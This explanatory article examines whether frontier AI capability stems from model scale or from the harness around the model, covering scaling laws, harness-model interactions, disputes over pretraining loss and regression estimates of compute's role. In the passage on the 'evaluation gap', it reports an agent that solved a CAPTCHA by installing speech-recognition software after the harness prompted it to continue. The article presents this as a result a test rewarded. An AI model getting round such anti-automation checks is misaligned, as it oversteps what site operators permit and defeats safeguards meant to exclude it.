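# Model scale or surrounding system: what determines frontier AI capability

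## What do "the model", "scale" and "the system" mean in this debate?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of them are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code and instructions to other programs. Ordinary software supplies the network with information and acts on its output, and both run in data centres full of specialised chips. Researchers and engineers disagree about which of these parts accounts for what the best systems can do. Some credit the size of the network and the computation spent on training it, while others credit what surrounds the network. The answer affects forecasts of AI progress. It also affects regulation, because rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation rely on that amount being a good indicator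 of what a model can do. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

### How developers make a model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each next token. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but little else. Developers then refine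 the model, partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, some procedure scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to favour the kind of output that scored well. In mathematics and programming, a program can score the attempts automatically by checking the answers. In this debate, "the model" means the network with its weights fixed after training.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Scale means model size, training data and training compute together. Run-time compute is the computation a finished model uses while working on a task, for example when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*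 attributes the gains since early 2025 increasingly to later-stage training and run-time compute, and less to larger models alone.

### From model to agent

A model by itself turns text into text. It can write the command to run a set of software tests, but other software, the harness, has to execute that command. Many papers call the harness a scaffold.

Suppose a user asks for a bug fix. The harness builds a prompt from the request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command to run the tests. The harness runs it, adds the error message to the prompt and calls the model again. The model now proposes an edit, and the loop continues until the model reports that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit. An agent is a model together with a harness, acting over many steps like this. On long jobs, the working history outgrows the context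 window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Many harnesses then use compaction, replacing the history with a summary so the agent can continue.

In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) lists four parts that a harness must have: a loop, an interface to tools, context management, and controls that do not depend on the model following instructions. Without the loop, the model answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot access the files. Without context management, useful information gets lost in the accumulated history, and without controls, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses the notation H[M] for model M inside harness H, and treats the task's environment and success criteria as separate from both.

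"The system" is the loosest of the three terms. When people describe products, the system includes the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. When people contrast the system with the model, however, they mean everything that affects a result except the weights: the harness, tools, run-time compute and hardware.

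### A common unit for different improvements

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a web-browsing test, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert gains into training compute. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, then measure it again after adding an improvement such as a web browser. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would have needed to reach the higher result. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

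Their example of Toolformer shows how the method works. Toolformer was a model of 6.7 billion parameters, further trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts, arithmetic and dates it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The unit's obvious weakness is that the number depends on the test as much as on the improvement. By the same method, training GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and no gain on many other language tests.

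Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute grew by a factor of 300,000, so the estimate implies a 25-fold gain from better methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is harder to measure than raw compute because someone must first choose how to measure performance.

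### Where the boundary blurs

Hardware counts towards both model scale and the surrounding system. Chip memory and the speed of the links between chips limit how large a model a developer can train in a reasonable time. Later, the hardware that serves the model determines how fast and cheaply it runs, and so how much run-time compute anyone can afford.

Architecture, the way a network's calculations are arranged, is part of the model but not part of its scale, since two models of the same size and training compute can have different architectures. How much an architecture helps can still depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient target for prediction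 error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. They therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) rather than a single number, where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old one does with C. When f rises with C, the improvement can't be cleanly divided between the better design and the additional compute.

Developers now train models inside harnesses, which also blurs the line between the two. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to do household chores in a text game. One harness gave only terse descriptions of the tools, while a richer one explained them and listed the possible moves at each step. With one training method, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rich harness scored 22.5 percentage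 points higher than the same model given that harness only after training. The size of the effect at the frontier is unknown, but frontier companies do similar training. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model natively trained in compaction, which the harness had previously handled. A technique that counts as part of the system can therefore soon become part of the model. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats innovations in systems as early indicators of what frontier models will later be able to do.

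### Three readings of "mainly"

"Capability comes mainly from the model" can be a claim about why today's systems differ, why systems have improved over the years, or what would be lost if a part were missing. An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. It uses a test of 100 programming tasks, two current models (P and Q), one model from 2024, a plain harness and an elaborate one. The shell is the tool that lets an agent run commands.

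| Model | Harness | Shell | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (2026) | elaborate | yes | 70 |
| Q (2026) | elaborate | yes | 68 |
| P (2026) | plain | yes | 50 |
| Q (2026) | plain | yes | 48 |
| 2024 model | elaborate | yes | 26 |
| 2024 model | plain | yes | 20 |
| P (2026) | elaborate | no | 4 |

For a customer choosing among today's products, the harness matters most, because it moves the score by 20 tasks, while the choice between P and Q moves it by 2. A historian explaining the progress since 2024 would credit the model. The score rose by 50 tasks, from 20 for the 2024 product to 70 for the best current one, and the new model accounts for 30 of those tasks if it is added before the new harness and 44 if it is added after. An engineer would name the shell as the part the best product could least do without. Removing it lowers the score by 66 tasks, compared with 44 for going back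 to the 2024 model and 20 for going back to the plain harness. Yet the shell explains none of the differences between products and none of the progress, because every product had one all along.

Removal is the least clear of the three readings. Every agent scores zero without its model, so that result doesn't help settle the debate. A claim about removing a part therefore needs to specify what replaces it.

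### Main effects and interactions

The historian's answer had a range, 30 to 44, because the new harness did more for the new model than for the old one. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. A main effect is the average effect of a factor across all levels of the other. Here is a second invented case, with scores in per cent:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
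|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Average | 55 | 49 | 52 |

The main effect of the model is 4 points in favour of B, and that of the harness is 6 points in favour of X. Neither figure would help someone choose a combination, because the effect of the harness depends on the model. Moving from X to Y lowers model A's score by 20 points and raises model B's by 8, and the best combination is model A in harness X, even though A has the worse average. If Y lowered both models' scores by 6 points, there would be no interaction, and the two main effects would fully describe the differences between combinations. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the total variance of scores into model, harness and interaction terms. In the invented table, their shares are about 6, 15 and 79 per cent.

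*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports real results of this kind. It tested five models in four harnesses, and its tests included 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the harness OpenHands, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1 per cent of these tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2 per cent. In PI, a much sparser harness, Claude solved 30.2 per cent and GPT 60.3 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the interaction accounts for about two thirds of the variance among these four scores. However, these two harnesses are the most extreme pair in the study, and GPT also led in the other two. Claude's lead in OpenHands was five tasks in a single run, and a repeat might erase it. The change from a five-task lead for Claude to a nineteen-task lead for GPT is harder to attribute to chance.

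### What counts as capability

"Capability" also has more than one meaning. It usually means a benchmark score, the result of running one model in one harness on a fixed set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues complain that people read this score as a fact about the model, a measure of the field's progress and a description of a deployable agent, when only the last is well defined.

Capability can also mean the best result that anyone could get from a model with enough effort, and the work of getting that result is called elicitation. In tests by Li and colleagues, the Chinese model Kimi K3 solved 11 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks in the OpenHands harness and 29 per cent in another, openJiuwen, so a tester who used only OpenHands would have missed more than half of what the model could do. In an essay on scaffolds, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues recommend using only the harness that people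 will really use to measure typical performance, and taking the best result from several harnesses to measure the maximum.

A system's test score can differ from its usefulness at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better in tests than in practice. Sometimes the lower-scoring system even behaves in the way many employers would prefer. Li and colleagues describe a web task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to deal with it. Two harnesses stopped there and scored zero. The openJiuwen harness sent an automatic message to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the check and earned full marks.

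### Three positions

**Scale decides.** On this view, capability comes from larger models, more data and, above all, more compute. Its best-known statement is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Support also comes, unexpectedly, from a study of better methods by Gundlach and colleagues. Most of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct comes from two changes that help more at larger scale. They suggest that growing budgets, more than a stream of new ideas, may have driven what looks like steady progress in algorithms. However, they trained only very small models, of up to 29 million parameters, and extrapolated the results. Their evidence also concerns pretraining and improvement over the years, so it has no bearing on why two of today's agents differ.

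**The system decides.** In a 2024 essay on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory, Matei Zaharia and colleagues gave an early statement of this view and introduced the term "compound AI systems". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) reports that they define these as systems that tackle AI tasks with multiple interacting components. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) summarizes their claim that better performance increasingly comes from such systems rather than from a standalone language model. The software engineer Addy Osmani goes further in *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), writing from his own practice that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. Zhang and colleagues defend a narrower version, the "Binding Constraint Thesis", which covers only long tasks and models of comparable strength. Because the models compared are nearly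 equal, there is little room for the model to make a difference.

Li and colleagues argue that the value of a harness depends on the model and the task, and that evaluators should test the three together. For four of their five models, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. *HarnessX* (2026) argues that the model and the harness need each other, because no change to a harness can supply reasoning that the model lacks, and a model trained in a fixed harness never exercises abilities that the harness doesn't call for. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that harness design and later-stage training are not separable choices. If they are right, a question such as "how much of this score is due to the model?" may have no single answer, even with perfect data. How often that happens depends on how strongly the model and harness interact. Where the interaction is small, the main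 effects still give a usable ranking of models and of harnesses.

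## How well does scale predict what a model can do?

In "The Bitter Lesson," the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argues from the history of AI that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but simpler methods that used more computation later overtook those programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

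Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about computation in general. Sutton thought two methods, learning and search, could use unlimited amounts of it, and search uses it while the program is working on a problem. The essay therefore supports run-time compute as well as large models. It covers decades of research and doesn't estimate how much a model improves with ten times the compute. Scaling laws provided that estimate a year later.

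### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data or training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a long text.

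In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss followed a power law. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut loss by about a tenth, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. Their fit implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Consistent with this, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on just 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

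Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models to find the compute-optimal split between parameters and training tokens, meaning the split that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on a broad test of academic knowledge, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

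They summarized their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

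### A worked example

Training compute is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The loss formula predicts 1.69 + 0.083 (the model term) + 0.163 (the data term), or about 1.937. With ten times the compute, the equal-growth rule multiplies both N and D by √10, or about 3.16, and the predicted loss falls to 1.865.

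Ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by 29 per cent. The other 1.69 can't be removed at all, so the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises only from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent.

The published constants contain an error, which shows up when the extra compute goes entirely to model size or entirely to data. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and refitted the formula, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

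| Use of compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times, split equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| Ten times, all on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Ten times, all on data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.859 | 1.931 |

With the 2022 constants, putting all of a ten-fold increase in compute into data gives the lowest loss, which contradicts the paper's advice to grow model size and data equally. With the 2024 constants, the equal split is best, and the optimum for Chinchilla's budget is about 73 billion parameters, close to what DeepMind chose. The correction therefore supports the 20-to-1 rule, but it also shows how sensitive such formulas are, since two fits to much the same experiments give different ways to divide the same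 increase.

### From loss to tasks

The scaling laws matter to this debate only if lower loss means better performance on tasks, and there is good evidence that it does under controlled conditions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes that had the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Models with equal loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then it improved.

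The thresholds are one reason why the relationship between loss and task performance is less regular than the one between compute and loss. Another is that loss is an average over every token, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill, so a small change in the average can hide a large change in, say, algebra. On long tasks, a small improvement at each step can also raise the score sharply. An agent that has to get 50 steps right in a row completes 36 per cent of tasks if it succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time, and 61 per cent if it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which the loss doesn't measure.

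Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that advocates of scale often conflate. The weak claim is that error falls as a power law of compute, and experiments can refute it. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They consider the strong claim unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint when OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

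### How large are today's frontier models?

Frontier companies generally keep the size and training compute of their models secret. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and second author on the 2020 scaling paper, said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said these included some that had pushed the frontier forward. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so 10²⁶ is about 300 times as much. California's and New York's laws on frontier models also begin to apply at 10²⁶ operations.

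Outside estimates had been higher. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and lowered the guess after McCandlish's statement. He now suggests about 450 billion active parameters, the ones used to process any one token (many current models use only a fraction of their weights at a time). At the 60 tokens per parameter he assumes, the 6ND rule gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below McCandlish's ceiling. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ for the larger Claude Fable 5 and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the still larger model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027. These are one person's inferences from prices and chip speeds, and the size of his revision shows how uncertain they are.

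McCandlish concluded that training compute is a less accurate guide to the frontier than outsiders assume, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. His colleague Jared Kaplan went further, saying that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, according to the technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So a company's total supply of chips may still predict its position even if the compute used to train its latest model does not.

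### What very large models gained

Many researchers compare models across years using the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Single benchmarks work poorly for this because old models fail the hard ones and new models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The index uses the overlaps between many benchmarks to place all the models on one scale. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. By late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

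Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Pretraining did not improve sharply at the same time, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025.

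The table shows some of the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, as 机器之心 reports them, next to scores on Anthropic's version of the index. That version gives recent models higher scores than Epoch AI's does. Each company measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within a company. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one.

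| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
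| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so its lower loss did come with more capability, even though it is often remembered as the model that showed the limits of scale. It still trailed the reasoning models o1 and o3, which scored 15 and 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

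Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, seemed to restore the reputation of very large models. Its loss was 0.250, against 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fourteen months earlier. *Over eight months of progress in two* argued from the model's index score that Anthropic had made at least half a year of normal progress in two months. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted Anthropic's scores and saw a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a moderately steeper trend. Larger size is a plausible cause of the jump, but Anthropic changed other things too. Five months of better methods were also enough to cancel any advantage the larger model had from its size. By September 2026, Opus 5.5, from a smaller line of models, had a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5, whose loss matched that of Mythos Preview.

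### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI released its loss figures as part of a proposal by its chief scientist, Pachocki, that developers adopt perplexity as a common yardstick and agree on limits that nobody crosses until methods for monitoring AI have caught up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) bases the proposal on the argument that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a network to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge body of data. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team already preferred loss to task benchmarks, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

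Unlike a benchmark, perplexity doesn't max out at 100 per cent, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he admits he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, puts the recent rate of decline at 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027.

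Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. A cap between 0.88 and 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. He also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could raise a model's loss by changing the last phase of pretraining, with so little effect on the finished product that no customer would notice. He adds that a cap would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models.

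Comparing loss between companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that correcting for this is not hard.

The two sides disagree more about which period to generalize from than about the facts. In 2024 and 2025, capability rose steeply while loss stayed nearly constant, which is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's view that pretraining produces the intelligence and other methods merely harness it. One could reply that reinforcement learning drew out abilities already in the base model. The 2026 figures fit his view better. Anthropic reported loss and index scores for seven models dated June to November 2026, and the order by loss is almost the same as the order by score. The only exception is an unreleased model from August, which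 scored slightly below Opus 5.5 despite a lower loss. Loss seems to predict capability fairly well among models with similar training after pretraining, and badly when that training differs.

Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before, yet capability indexes show no change in trend at that point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from a later METR research note. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance in a long chain of reasoning, and progress in that ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays almost constant. On this hypothesis, OpenAI mainly improved its models' use of output tokens until 2025 and mainly reduced their loss in 2026, so the indexes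 rose steadily throughout.

### The sceptics and the replies

Some critics doubt that scale is a good predictor. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. According to the summary of Hooker's paper in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), she also holds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Hooker had raised similar doubts about laws that use compute to decide which models need oversight in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

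Her examples compare parameters, and an advocate of scale can reply that scale also includes training data. BLOOM's developers trained it on 366 billion tokens, about two per parameter, a tenth of what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on 15 trillion. By the 6ND rule, training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations for Llama-3 8B and 3.9 × 10²³ for BLOOM, so a smaller model can easily use more training compute than a larger one.

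Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Llama-3 8B. Hoffmann's formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon with either set of constants, yet Llama does better on tests. The formula was fitted to one body of text and one way of training, and Meta's were different. When models come from different developers or different years, a prediction from compute alone can be wrong by a factor of five or more. Compute may be a better predictor at the frontier, where it accounts for most of the differences in performance in a regression by Mertens and colleagues.

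Hooker's broader prediction, that returns from scale are fading, looked stronger before the loss figures came out. Raschka reads them as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the flat stretch before 2026 to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years, and the sudden drop afterwards to the company fixing the problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the curve reflects one company's engineering problems as much as any scaling law. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, argues more generally that getting a better model out of more compute is harder than the scaling laws suggest.

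Raschka would like to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training compute instead of time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the compute used for each point, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better use of the same compute.

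## How much model progress came from more compute, and how much from better methods?

Outsiders have to rely on public models and estimates to divide progress between compute and methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the most detailed attempt for recent years in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that growing compute drives progress at the frontier, while better methods mostly make smaller models cheaper. The first conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain compute figure.

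### How the regression works

Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Its creators made it because the best models had stalled on an older exam, MMLU, at 86 to 87 per cent, as *MMLU-Pro* (2024) explains. After correcting each score for lucky guesses, Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score y. Log-odds can take any value, so the equation never predicts a score above 100 per cent. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is training compute, calculated with the 6ND rule. Multiplying compute by ten adds β to the log-odds. The term δ stands for progress in methods that the whole field shares, and has one value for each of three release periods of nine to twelve months. The term ν stands for a developer's "secret sauce" and has one value for each developer.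 The remainder, ε, covers an individual model's tuning and specialization, as well as luck and errors in the data.

The fitted value of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score. For example, it raises a score of 20 per cent (log-odds of −1.39) to 36 per cent (log-odds of −0.60).

| Change | Added log-odds | A score of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute | 0.79 × 1 = 0.79 | 36% |
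| 5,000 times the compute | 0.79 × 3.7 = 2.9 | 82% |
| Shared methods, first to last period | 0.69 | 33% |
| Models at the 10th and 90th percentile of ε | 0.79 × 1.61 = 1.27 | 47% |

Mertens and colleagues describe shared methods as a 7.5-fold gain because a developer would need 7.5 times the compute to get the 0.69 that those methods added. All of that gain came between the first and second periods. The last row reflects a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models, after allowing for compute, period and developer. A single company can therefore get very different results from the same compute, although some of that spread must be noise.

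### What the regression found

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, the developer 14 per cent and the period about 7 per cent. The other 47 per cent is specific to individual models. Many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with the same recorded compute but different scores, which inflates this last share.

Differences among hundreds of mostly small models are weak evidence about progress at the frontier, so Mertens and colleagues compared the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B at 30.2 per cent, with the top model of the last, GPT-4.5 at 84.6 per cent. The log-odds rose by 2.5. By their estimate, compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the entire rise. Shared methods added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the term for individual models subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size.

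Their best-known result is that compute's share of the top model's performance grew from 77 to 88 per cent. These are shares of the score's level, so they depend on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if counting starts at about 10¹⁸ operations, but starting at 10²² would give 52 and 81 per cent. The breakdown of the rise in the score doesn't depend on the starting point, so it is the better guide to where progress came from.

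### Does the 5,000-fold increase hold up?

Llama 2 was not really the best model of its time, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, well within the first period. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 82.4 per cent on the older MMLU and Llama 2 70B scored 69.5. GPT-4 also used far more compute, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations according to Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, against 8 × 10²³ for Llama 2. Measured from GPT-4 instead of Llama 2, the increase in compute is 190-fold rather than 5,000-fold.

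The GPT-4.5 figure is a bigger problem. Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6 operations, or about 4 × 10²⁷. For proprietary models, they relied on estimates from the website of Alan D. Thompson, an independent analyst (not their co-author). Thompson (2026) warns that a listed size of 2 trillion parameters could be anything from 1 to 4 trillion. His *Models Table* also counts every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token. N in the 6ND rule should include only the active parameters, which can be a tenth of the total.

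The estimated hardware implies a much smaller amount of compute. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would have performed 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 165 days would have taken about 700,000 chips at that speed.

The next table repeats the calculation with these alternatives, keeping β at 0.79. It uses an MMLU-Pro score of about 49 per cent for GPT-4, estimated by assuming that GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 in log-odds was the same as on MMLU.

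| Comparison | Growth in compute | Log-odds from compute | Total rise | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, as published | 5,000-fold | 2.9 | 2.5 | 115% |
| Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, hardware estimate | 150- to 710-fold | 1.7 to 2.2 | 2.5 | 68 to 89% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, published compute | 190-fold | 1.8 | about 1.7 | about 100% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, hardware estimate | 6- to 27-fold | 0.6 to 1.1 | about 1.7 | 35 to 65% |
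| Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, all parameters | 80-fold | 1.5 | 1.8 | 81% |
| Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.8 | 26% |

Replacing Llama 2 with GPT-4 makes little difference by itself, because it lowers growth in both compute and performance. Correcting GPT-4.5's compute matters much more. It also lowers the 88 per cent figure to between 74 and 80 per cent, which removes the supposed rise from 77 per cent.

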